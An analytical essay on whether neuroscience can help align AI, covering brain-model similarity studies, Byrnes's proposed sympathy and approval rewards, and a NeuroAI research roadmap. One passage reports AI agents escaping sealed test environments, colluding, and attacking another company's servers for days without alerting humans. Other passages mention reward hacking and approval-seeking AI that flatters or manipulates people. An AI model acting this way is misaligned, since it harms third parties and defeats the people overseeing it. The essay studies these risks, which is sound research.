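Beyond a fairly small size, larger language models may not predict brain activity any better. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted it as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Larger models also represent each word with more numbers, which makes it easier to fit almost any data. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers corrected for this, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

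It is also unclear what the match consists of. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. BERT-type models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but their context-sensitive representations did not consistently predict it better than fixed word vectors, which represent "bank" the same way whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution. Much of the match may therefore come from the meanings of individual words, and little of it from models and brains processing sentences in the same way.

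Jia's *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) applied much stricter tests to existing brain recordings. The controls included random features with as many dimensions as the real ones, and real features shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The language model improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of the 146 overall comparisons survived the controls. Jia also planted a signal and confirmed that the method could detect it. However, most of the 414 comparisons came from a single dataset, so the result is better evidence that the usual scores are fragile than that no real similarity exists.

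### What a match with the brain can show

A more basic criticism would apply even if the scores were robust. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that predicting a brain's activity does not prove that a model works like a brain. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time shown on a mechanical clock, though the two have almost no mechanism in common.

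Bowers and colleagues support this with an experiment in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, with each patch's position indicating the kind of object in the picture. A network learned to classify the pictures by the patches. For some placements, its similarity to the visual cortex of macaques was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs, although monkeys don't recognise objects by such patches. They add that even untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. A network's ranking can also vary widely between tests. One network scored 0.783 on one test of early visual cortex, among the top ten, and 0.245 on another, outside the top 110.

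"Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision" (Bowers et al., 2022) argues that deep networks account for almost none of the findings of a century of research on human vision. It recommends testing networks with controlled experiments that change one thing at a time, rather than ranking them by how well they predict human responses. For example, when a picture combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people see a cat, while many networks have classified it by its texture.

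The article drew many replies. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that some claims about networks were exaggerated, but answered that any list of differences describes only the networks of its time. Some newer networks rely on shape much as people do, and some match or outperform people on distorted images. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, defended shared public benchmarks and complained that the critics had offered no alternative. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, regard networks as a language for expressing hypotheses, which implies that the failure of one network refutes only one hypothesis. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, thought the mismatch was "pervasive and worsening"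 but blamed training data and learning algorithms more than the networks' design.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues responded that they wanted more kinds of model, including some that explain experimental results but can't process photographs, and that they had never wanted researchers to abandon networks.

The replies make a good case for networks as a research tool, but a useful tool need not share the brain's mechanisms, so they do not refute the clock example. Wichmann and colleagues' point matters more for the disanalogy argument, because it means critics have to keep checking that argument's first premise. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a tougher standard: a model must match both behaviour and internal representations as closely as brain measurements allow. This standard would rule out some of the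 weaker claims of similarity.

Even a perfect match between two agents' representations would be little evidence that they have the same motives. A nurse and a poisoner, for example, may have the same detailed understanding of what a dose will do. More formally, suppose two agents represent every possible outcome s with the same list of numbers, f(s), and each chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum, w·f(s). If one agent's weights are w and the other's are −w, they rank the outcomes in opposite order even though their representations are identical.

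The studies of brain similarity don't test this. Shen and colleagues used scans of people who were looking at photographs and made no choices that affected anyone. The language models matched especially well with limbic regions, which people often associate with emotion. This result means only that the models and those regions grouped the pictures in similar ways. Shared representations could still help designers, since a system that already represents distress much as we do may be easier to train to care about it.

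### Three transfer claims

The table applies the disanalogy argument to three claims:

- **Robust vision:** a network can become as hard to fool as a person by using the visual features that people use.
- **Sympathy:** whatever makes people care about one another will make an AI system care about people.
- **Working memory limits:** AI systems can keep only a few things in mind at once, as people do, and will lose track of complicated plans for the same reason.

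Each entry gives how a difference affects the claim and, if applicable, the level of Marr's scheme at which the difference arises.

| Difference | Robust vision | Sympathy | Working memory limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Probably none | Unknown (algorithmic) | None |
| Training data | Defeats it unless engineers add data from people (algorithmic) | Unknown (algorithmic) | None |
| Source of reward | None | Defeats it unless designers supply a similar reward (computational) | None |
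| Learning after deployment | None | Defeats it if sympathy needs constant upkeep (algorithmic) | None |
| Body with needs | Weakens it if seeing well requires moving about (algorithmic) | Defeats it if sympathy reuses one's own pain (algorithmic, implementation) | None |
| Speed and copying | None | None, though both make mistakes more costly | None |
| Design of memory | None | None | Defeats it (algorithmic) |

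Robust vision is the most promising case, because engineers can supply what the networks lack. Linsley and colleagues mapped the parts of a picture that people find most useful for recognising an object, then trained networks, still using backpropagation, to rely on the same parts. The networks' sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool them, became more like that of people, and their match with monkey neurons improved.

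People can hold about four items in visual short-term memory, but this limit doesn't carry over to transformers, which have no separate store of this kind. As The Transmitter describes, a transformer uses its input as working memory, adding each new word to the text and processing the longer text again. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's input limit as a million tokens. Models do overlook things in long inputs, but a supervisor would be badly mistaken to expect an AI to lose track of a plan after four steps.

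Engineers can deliberately build a human limitation into an AI system, which can improve the system without making it a better model of humans. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports on transformers whose memory of recent words fades, trained on about as much language as a child receives. They learned language better than ordinary transformers but were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word.

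Sympathy has the most conditional entries because so little is known about its mechanism. Brain research could settle some of them. For example, if people who can't feel pain turned out to be just as sympathetic as everyone else, the objection about bodies would be much weaker.

### Shared principles and separate machines

Garrett Baker, in *Neuroscience and Alignment*, makes the most optimistic case for transfer. He argues that biological and artificial networks share fundamental principles, which makes insights from one much more likely to work in the other. He thinks the brain probably works for the same reasons artificial networks do, so whatever produces human values would already be in a form that suits a neural network. He contrasts this with work on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), which he says starts from idealised agents. In his view, translating the results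 of that work into neural networks might be as hard as building general AI from scratch.

Baker also responds to the concern that human values may be incompatible with artificial networks. If they are, he says, every other way of giving such networks human values also looks less promising. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes that RLHF will instil human values, but not to someone who wants an AI that is merely obedient or well contained.

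One commenter objected that moral reasoning fits the human brain as a puddle fits its hole, because it is continually shaped by social pressure and biological limits, such as our inability to make our brains twice as large. If the same algorithms ran in a brain 357 times the size, the fit might disappear. Baker replied that most people would still find it hard to lose the drives that stop them killing their friends and family, and that finding out what our values depend on is a technical problem. He may be right that it is technical, but it is the same problem as finding out whether the second premise of the disanalogy argument is true, and shared principles don't solve it.

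The Transmitter's essay takes the opposing view that the brain is only one way to build intelligence. Although AI once borrowed from neuroscience, transformers lack the looping connections that brains use to keep track of time, and their attention mechanism multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward to do with neurons. The essay predicts that the fields will keep diverging for as long as AI runs on digital computers. This is a strong argument that engineers don't need the brain to build intelligent machines but, like the bitter lesson, it doesn't settle what those machines should be taught.

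Defenders of transfer often reply that aeroplane designers learned from birds without copying them. However much the Wright brothers took from birds, the same physics applies to birds and aeroplanes. The lift on a wing is ½ρv²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. None of these terms requires feathers, so an engineer can leave them out.

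The analogy with birds and aeroplanes works because both fly through the same air. Brains and vision models also share a visible world, which may be why they represent some of it in similar ways. There is no obvious shared environment that would give them similar motives, since developers can train a network to pursue almost any reward, kind or cruel. Anyone who wants to give a network humanlike sympathy has to create the shared conditions deliberately, which requires knowing which conditions of human life matter for sympathy.

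## Copying the sources of human kindness into a reward function

Steven Byrnes has spent years trying to find out which conditions produce human sympathy, and he thinks many of the important ones are innate features of the steering subsystem. If researchers could identify the circuits behind compassion and the wish for approval, programmers might be able to write a reward function that has the same effect in a machine.

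*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) concerns a future AI that learns as the cortex does, rather than an LLM. Byrnes expects someone to build such an AI eventually. It would learn by forming a model of the world, predicting the results of possible actions and estimating how rewarding they would be, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran. Programmers could give it any reward function they liked, and Byrnes calls this choice by far the most important point at which developers could intervene. He imagines that the obvious choices have already produced a "ruthless sociopath AI", which lies and cheats whenever that earns reward, and that its worried programmers have asked him what to write instead.

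### A small system that steers a large one

On this theory, as Marblestone explains it in Asterisk, the learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It produces little of use at birth, like a neural network with random weights, and improves with experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which change far less over a lifetime. Rewards for survival and reproduction would come too late for an animal to learn from them, so animals evolved intermediate rewards for things like warmth, play and company. Squirrels and people have learning subsystems with much the same structure. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other largely because their innate rewards differ.

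Marblestone cites some findings consistent with this. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which makes sense if evolution put many special-purpose circuits there and gave the cortex a general way of learning. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a tiny brain seems able to train its parts with different signals.

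This evidence supports the general picture more strongly than it supports the hope of finding kindness there, because a mouse that seeks company may just dislike being alone.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to a learned idea

Evolution can supply hunger more easily than shame, because the body can monitor its own energy stores. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, but the hypothalamus has no innate concept of a scientist and no way to identify which neurons in the cortex will come to represent one. Cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general difficulty of connecting abstract symbols to things in the world.

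Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict one particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for tears or goosebumps, using whatever is going on in the learning subsystem. Suppose x lists the activity of the neurons that feed into an assessor, w lists the strengths of their connections, and s is the signal that actually follows. The simplest rule that would do the job is

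prediction = w·x

change in w ∝ (s − w·x)x,

which strengthens the connections that improve the prediction and weakens those that spoil it. The prediction can then act as a trigger in its own right. The hypothalamus still has no concept of a scientist, but a thought about one can now set off shame.

One of Byrnes's best-developed examples is laughter. He believes that circuits in the hypothalamus make us laugh when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, and researchers have found such circuits in rats by tickling them. This instinct makes a baby laugh at peekaboo, and it can make an adult laugh at an awkward remark as the corresponding assessor learns to recognise subtler mixtures of safety and danger.

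An engineer who copied this arrangement would have to decide when the assessors should stop learning. If an assessor that has learned to recognise human distress keeps learning after the AI invents a device that makes miserable people smile, it may start to classify those people as happy. If the programmers freeze it beforehand, the AI may later understand the world in such different terms that the assessor's old connections no longer detect distress. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable. He points out that human societies face the same dilemma, and he leans towards letting the learning continue.

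### Knowing that an act is harmful, and caring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and first author of the 2022 call for investment in NeuroAI, starts from existing LLM agents. In The Transmitter he describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in its own sealed environment. They broke out and began to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went back to work when another urged it on. A few withdrew, and almost none tried to alert a human.

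Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an act is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. Researchers could test for caring in this sense by altering a model's internal representation of harm and seeing whether its actions change.

However, the definition does not separate good motives from bad ones. A sadist also counts as caring under it, because the harmfulness of an act changes what a sadist does. The agent that objected was not wholly indifferent either, since the prospect of harm briefly changed its behaviour, but its concern did not last once another agent applied a little pressure.

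Zador hopes to give AI systems wants as durable as those of animals. His essay describes the good behaviour that LLMs learn in their final round of training as a veneer that comes off easily. Hunger is an example of a lasting want, although people on hunger strike defy it.

Zador's argument therefore applies to systems that people use now. Byrnes writes for the programmers of a brain-like AI that doesn't yet exist, and he proposes particular rewards for it. Marblestone is more interested in whether Byrnes is right about the brain, partly for the sake of neuroscience. He himself suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions.

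### Sympathy reward

In Byrnes's scheme, a person gets "sympathy reward" from thinking that someone else feels good or bad. Leaving out a great deal, the rule is

reward = f × v,

where v is how good or bad the learner takes the other person to be feeling, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's happiness is rewarding and a friend's misery is unpleasant. For an enemy the signs are reversed, which produces schadenfreude. Byrnes is inclined to keep f above zero in an AI, since an agent without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. He hesitates because a system that lacks an emotion altogether may be worse at simulating it in other people.

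A learner with this reward comes to want its friends to be happy. But v is only the learner's estimate, so the learner can also raise its reward without helping. Suppose a friend's misery gives v = −5. Hours of help might bring it up to 3. Looking away, or deciding that the friend isn't really suffering, brings the reward to 0 with almost no effort. Byrnes thinks people constantly make such choices without realising it, and that whether they empathise with someone or shut them out depends largely on which feels better.

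He would probably add a reward for paying attention to people. In the example, that reward would have to exceed 5 before attending to the miserable friend felt better than looking away. The reward also wouldn't stop an AI from paying close attention to someone but misjudging what she feels.

The AI would also have to sympathise with the right things. Humans seem to have innate detectors for things like faces, gaits, voices and soft touch. These reliably lead us to care about family members and not about bacteria, though people disagree about flies. An AI whose sympathy was too narrow would be indifferent to human welfare, while one whose sympathy was too broad might spend resources on teddy bears. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI's sympathy to people and let animals benefit from people's concern for them, which he thinks most people have when it requires no sacrifice. But it often does require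 sacrifice. Making farm animals more comfortable, for example, raises the price of meat.

Even if this worked, an AI moved only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks the motives that keep humans from doing such things grow out of our concern for how others see us.

### Approval reward

"Approval reward" comes from the same circuit when the other person's feelings are about the learner. For example, when someone tells a joke, a friend's delight is rewarding. The learner comes to want its friends and idols to like it, admire it and give it credit for helping them. Byrnes suggests that we want a person's approval in proportion to how much thinking about that person stirs us, which would explain why praise from a hero matters so much.

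The reward also extends to imagined audiences. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they cannot flatter or deceive in person. Byrnes thinks this produces pride and a self-image that may include honesty, respect for other people's wishes and obedience to social norms. These are partly concerns about how one acts, regardless of the consequences, so they can restrain an agent that would otherwise pursue pleasure by any means.

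An AI that wanted immediate approval would flatter people. If it wanted their approval eventually, it might brainwash them, then alter their brains so that they could feel more admiration for it than any human has ever felt for anything. Byrnes also expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because people react immediately to how honest it seems.

So Byrnes hopes to make an AI honest by a less direct route. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Or he might love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes prefers the second process, which starts from what the learner enjoys. He believes his own scrupulous honesty grew this way out of an innate dislike of confusion, and that an AI with the same dislike and a wish for approval might come to take pride in finding out the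 truth and sharing it.

This is introspective evidence from one person, and plenty of people who hate being confused are happy to confuse others. The mechanism is uncertain too. If it worked only because the AI mistakenly assumed everyone shared its tastes, a clever AI would notice the mistake. Byrnes now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which might persist at high intelligence, but he admits he hasn't worked out the details.

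Sympathy and approval would also have to stay in balance. An AI that wanted everyone on heroin but was too proud to break social norms might slowly change the norms. Byrnes answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over. This doesn't follow, as he partly concedes, because the change from useless to overwhelming could be abrupt, and a setting that worked for a weak AI might fail once the AI had more options.

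### Whether kindness depends on other people's power

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes's (2025) biggest concern about copying social instincts was probably that they may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. He feared that these conditions may have to last for as long as the agent runs, and that developers couldn't provide anything like them for an AI.

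By July 2026 Byrnes had gone back and forth on whether approval reward would restrain an AI much more powerful than people, and he set out the arguments as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining discovery would not restrain it. Approval reward might get people of similar power to cooperate but do nothing to protect them from an AI that could easily overpower them.

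The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind it, yet is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with people who will think less of him for it. So he must be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist still suspects that pride depends on occasional contact with real people who might object, since people do start to behave badly or irrationally without it.

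Byrnes concludes that virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. This is more hopeful than his position in 2025, but the new evidence is thin, consisting mainly of introspection and the example of a ruler whose government detained opponents without trial.

The concern about speed is harder to dismiss. Byrnes imagines an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person. If someone spoke to it every day, it would do 100 days' worth of human thinking between conversations, like a person who hears from others three or four times a year. If pride does need regular contact with real people, that may be too little contact.

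### What the programme has delivered

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2024) described reverse-engineering human social instincts as his main project and reported a great deal of progress, including a sketch of a brain circuit that might produce compassion and norm-following. In 2025 he turned from neuroscience to alignment, and compared the change to going from zipping down a street to wading through waist-deep mud.

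By then Byrnes had two plans. Developers could plant a desire in the AI directly, such as a desire to obey or to invent a better solar cell, or they could copy human social instincts into its reward function. He thought both plans had severe and possibly insoluble problems. He doubted that a planted desire would keep its intended meaning as the AI went on learning, and it unnerved him that the resulting mind would be so unlike any agent that has ever existed. He still didn't know what an AI with human-like social instincts would do.

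In his July 2026 post, Byrnes says more about how to build one. The AI would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could refer to. Programmers might give it emotions of its own, or let it watch people and then search its network for the concepts it had formed. Ordinary software for detecting faces and speech could help direct its attention to people. It could learn sympathy from videos, but approval would require live conversation, because somebody has to react to the AI itself. Its developers could choose whom it admired. The biggest missing piece is a detailed model of human emotions, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon.

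Byrnes would use these methods to make what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would try to work out what humanity should do about superintelligence and tell people its conclusions, however unwelcome. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. People might not believe the AI. It would do the job badly if it cared too little about the future, and it might escape and act on its own if it cared too much.

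*My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), a review published on 4 December, repeats his previous year's account of the danger "with minor updates". That account has been essentially the same since 2019, and includes the view that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm more powerful than LLMs. His response to the danger changed more clearly during 2026. He began the year with two plans that both had problems, and by July he had a favourite design and was less afraid of unequal power. The December review opens with a joke that lists robustly positive interventions against AI risk among mythical animals.

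He set out to produce pseudocode for a reward function and ways of testing it in advance, and in July he said he was still very far from a fleshed-out plan. He proposed to study personality next. If people differ partly because their innate drives differ in strength, those differences might show which drive strengths produce adults who respect other people's wishes rather than override them.

### Whether a reward function can make a system value anything

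All of these proposals assume that the right rewards would give an AI the right values. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that rewards would supply only half of what motivation requires, because a desire also has to originate action from within the agent. On this view, living things originate action by harnessing random fluctuations in their own physical parts, while their structure, including anything like a reward function, constrains where the fluctuations lead. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations, so that each transistor holds its 0 or 1. Kiefer therefore argues that a program running on a digital computer can have a reward function but no desires for it to shape.

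One of Kiefer's illustrations is empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what happens to it:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is how unpredictable the agent's future states are, and H(S|A) is how unpredictable they remain once we know its actions. An agent that maximises the difference looks for situations where it can choose between many outcomes. Programmers can write this formula into software, but Kiefer thinks this isn't enough. In a living agent the physical process and the thinking are inseparable, and both end when the body dies, whereas a program can move to another machine.

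Kiefer treats reward hacking as a symptom of AI systems lacking something that living things have. A cleaning robot rewarded when its sensors register no mess may switch off its camera. But a person who looks away from a suffering friend does much the same thing. If living things also cheat their own rewards, the robot's behaviour is poor evidence of such a lack.

Defenders can also say that safety only requires caring in Zador's sense. If the harmfulness of the attack had reliably stopped OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's servers would have been safe from them whether or not the agents valued anything. Kiefer thinks AI systems are less likely to become successful schemers because they lack lifelike motivation. The incident is a reason not to take much comfort from that, since hundreds of agents kept up an attack for days without being alive. And if randomness is what AI systems lack, programmers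 can add random numbers. Kiefer would answer that simulated randomness isn't part of the machine's own physical activity, but it is unclear why that difference would affect what the AI does.

The argument is stronger when it concerns what kind of beings might replace us. Kiefer thinks it would be a disaster for life if AIs that felt and valued nothing took over from humans, however capable they were. Byrnes prefers social instincts to planted desires partly because he tentatively thinks an AI with human-like instincts would make a better successor species. If Kiefer is right, such an AI running on a digital computer would still value nothing, even if it treated people well.

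## The research programmes proposed since 2024

Byrnes has concentrated on a single mechanism. In November 2024, Patrick Mineault and 13 co-authors tried to assess everything neuroscience might offer AI safety, in a roadmap of about 100 pages. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds longevity and neuroscience research, employed Mineault and released the roadmap. His co-authors came from universities, research institutes and organisations that build tools for studying brains. Some of them would benefit from the spending they recommend, though they are often quite critical of individual proposals.

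They put each proposal through four steps:

1. **Specify.** They describe the idea, adding detail where the original was vague.
2. **Evaluate impact.** They ask which AI risks it would reduce, and prefer ideas that improve safety without greatly increasing capability.
3. **Evaluate feasibility.** They work out what the idea would need, such as particular tasks, animals, brain areas, recording equipment and amounts of data.
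4. **Recommend.** They identify the missing research and tools.

The method doesn't produce scores or a ranking, and it has no separate step for checking whether a cheaper approach unrelated to brains would work as well.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Train networks to predict how sensory neurons respond, then study what makes them robust | Robustness |
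| Build embodied digital twins | Simulate a brain and body using recordings of brain activity and behaviour | All, through simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain neuron by neuron, starting from its wiring | All, through simulation |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Build formal models of human thinking out of separate, checkable parts | All, through simulation, and assurance in particular |
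| Train AI on brain data | Adjust AI models so that their internal representations resemble human ones | Specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Find out what brains are trying to achieve, and give AI selected parts of it | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study the insides of AI models as neuroscientists study brains | Assurance |

A revised version in 2025 added an eighth proposal, an "evolutionary curriculum" aimed at specification, and Anthony Zador joined the authors.

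Mineault and colleagues use the label "simulation" for proposals to copy a human mind along with all its safety-relevant properties. The label describes a method rather than a safety problem, so these proposals depend heavily on whether a human mind is safe enough to copy.

### Embodied digital twins

An embodied digital twin is a simulation, learned from recordings, of a whole animal or person. It need not copy individual circuits. Researchers would first train a network to predict the next moment of brain activity and movement from earlier ones, much as an LLM predicts the next token. They would then connect the network to a virtual body in a simulated world, so that its actions change what it senses. Finally, they would train it on situations missing from the recordings. Mineault and colleagues compare this last stage to the training that turns an LLM into a chatbot.

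Parts of this already work in animals. Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to move a simulated rat's body in imitation of real rats, and the network's activity came to resemble activity in the rats' movement circuits. But researchers can record a large share of an animal's individual neurons only in tiny creatures such as zebrafish larvae and the roundworm *C. elegans*. For humans, they would have to combine many sparse recordings. Public archives hold about 100,000 hours of neural data, and ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, account for over 94% of the single-neuron recordings.

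Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a demanding criterion for success. If x(t) is the true state of the brain and body and x̂(t) is the simulation's prediction, starting from the state at time T₀, then

|x̂(t) − x(t)| < ε for all t > T₀,

where ε is the largest error allowed. Even a very good simulation would probably fail this, because small errors in a chaotic system grow until the prediction is useless, as they do in weather forecasts. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest judging long-run behaviour as one would judge a climate model. In the "embodied Turing test", a judge tries to tell a virtual beaver from a real one in a range of environments. The virtual beaver need not do exactly what the real one would have done, as long as it does the sorts of things beavers do.

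A simulation can fail this test, but passing it would be little evidence of safety, because a faithful virtual chimpanzee would sometimes attack its neighbours, as real chimpanzees do.

The argument that simulated humans would be safe goes back to Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that we could understand them, that they would inherit our values, and that the huge investment in scanning would give us warning. Mineault and colleagues see flaws in all three claims. We might not understand a mind that runs much faster than ours, human motives include aggression and a desire for power, and crude simulations might speed up work on better ones. They argue, however, that a simulation only has to be safer than the alternatives.

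They expect the technology to advance considerably within a few years, but say its value for safety rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. The main assumption is that brain data and a body would steer training towards the small fraction of intelligent systems that are safe for people, and the virtual rat provides no evidence for or against it.

### Biophysically detailed models

Researchers could also start from the wiring. They would map every neuron and connection, work out how each type of cell responds, and simulate the result. In one of the simplest versions, each neuron has a voltage V that leaks towards a resting level and rises with incoming current I:

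τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI.

Here τ sets the speed of the leak and R is the cell's electrical resistance. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. A simulation of the whole fruit-fly brain connects neurons like these according to the fly's connectome and reproduces aspects of how flies feed and groom.

Simulating more realistic neurons takes far more computing power. By Mineault and colleagues' figures, simulating 30,000 to 50,000 of them for one second takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even if computing time grew only in proportion to their number, simulating one second of its activity would take roughly a billion core-hours. Better software might cut this by a factor of 100. Mineault and colleagues still consider data the main bottleneck, because other teams have already simulated networks of simple neurons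 as large as the human brain.

A connectome usually doesn't include the strengths of the connections, the effects of chemicals that modulate whole regions, or the rules by which connections change with experience. These learning rules may matter most for alignment, because a simulated person who could not form memories would be of limited use, and one whose learning rules were slightly wrong might be kind at first but become less so over time.

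Scientists published the connectome of *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, in 1986. Mineault and colleagues still list it as an open task to find out how precisely even the smallest nervous system can be simulated from its structure. They propose collecting every available kind of data on one tiny organism and checking what a model needs. This is one of the best ideas in the roadmap because it could expose a fatal problem before anyone spends money on simulating larger brains.

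They call biophysical modelling challenging but perhaps the most direct route to a human-like AI. They think new microscopes justify another look at it, though people who want results within seven years have generally found it unattractive. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, have since strengthened that case by arguing that a connectome once projected to cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million.

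### Better cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs and decides what to do. Its parts are separate modules, so researchers could check each one on its own. The hope in this chapter of the roadmap is to capture people's inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let us learn from very little evidence. One example is the assumption that objects continue to exist when we can't see them.

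Attempts to write such assumptions down by hand have produced only small demonstrations. The contributors would instead record how people behave in a great many tasks, and use the data to help train three models:

- A behavioural model predicts what people will do in a given task.
- A cognitive model writes a readable program that could have produced the behaviour.
- An inference model works out what a mind with limited time and memory would conclude, given the program and some evidence.

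Researchers can run such a program forwards to simulate behaviour or backwards to explain it. Suppose a woman looks into a café and walks on. The program might contain several possible motives, such as disliking coffee or disliking queues, and weigh them using Bayes' rule:

P(motive | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | motive) × P(motive).

If there was a long queue and most people like coffee, the second motive is more probable.

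The readable program is the safety mechanism in this proposal. If an AI made its decisions by running the program, a supervisor could inspect the program before the AI acted. But if the program only describes what a large neural network has done so far, it could match that behaviour perfectly and still fail to predict what the network will do next.

The chapter recommends looking for tasks on which people greatly outperform AI, since people may be relying on an assumption that AI lacks. Its leading example is ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. Reasoning models have since improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, and their developers did not need a complete formal theory of human thought. The argument for cognitive architectures now rests more on making systems that people can check than on making them reason better.

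The contributors believed that the technology of 2024 was good enough to build all this. They expected the data and computing power to be expensive, and the new programming language they wanted to be about as hard to develop as PyTorch, which researchers use to build many neural networks. They found it somewhat reassuring that these risks are mostly independent. But if all three efforts have to succeed and each has an 80% chance, the project has about a 51% chance.

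### Inferring the brain's loss functions

A loss function is a score that training tries to lower, whereas a reward function is one it tries to raise. Both appeal to Mineault and colleagues because engineers could transfer them from brains to an AI without copying any neurons. They use the thought experiment of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. If its reward faded as it made more paperclips, as the pleasure of drinking fades once we are no longer thirsty, it would have less reason to continue. Designers could also leave out unwanted human drives, such as aggression.

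One way to look for the brain's loss functions is to train networks on different ones and see which network best predicts brain activity. So far researchers have not learned much this way. Across nine datasets, vision models' scores for similarity to the brain stayed roughly flat for six years. In a study of English speakers listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English matched the listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners were presumably not translating German, so such a match is weak evidence that a network and the brain share a loss function.

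The classic way to infer rewards is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make sense of it. For a choice between A and B, a researcher might assume that

P(the person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the reward from each option and β is how reliably the person picks the better one. This is the formula behind the reward models in RLHF, with β added.

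If someone chooses A 88% of the time, then β(R(A) − R(B)) is about 2. The data determine only this product. The person might prefer A by 2 points and choose fairly carefully (β = 1), or prefer it by 20 points and choose carelessly (β = 0.1). She might even prefer B by 2 points and tend to choose against her preference (β = −1). Watching her make more choices would not help, because reversing the signs of β and of every reward leaves all the predictions the same. Many smokers would say that the last case describes them quite well, and an AI that assumed they want what they choose might keep them supplied with cigarettes.

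Different reward functions can also imply the same behaviour in every situation researchers have observed and different behaviour elsewhere. Someone who never steals may value honesty or may fear the police. This ambiguity is especially worrying for alignment, which has to hold in situations nobody has tested.

Mineault and colleagues hope that brain recordings will narrow the possibilities. Some dopamine neurons seem to signal the error δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), so a researcher who also knew the brain's forecasts V could recover the reward:

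r = δ + V(now) − γV(next).

Even perfect recordings of the prediction error δ would leave the reward r uncertain without the forecast V. For any function Φ of the situation, adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to each reward and subtracting Φ from each forecast leaves δ unchanged. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the altered rewards favour the same actions as long as the AI discounts the future at the same rate as the person. Recordings would be more valuable if they could distinguish honesty from fear, for instance by showing whether circuits involved in fear become active when someone passes up a chance to steal.

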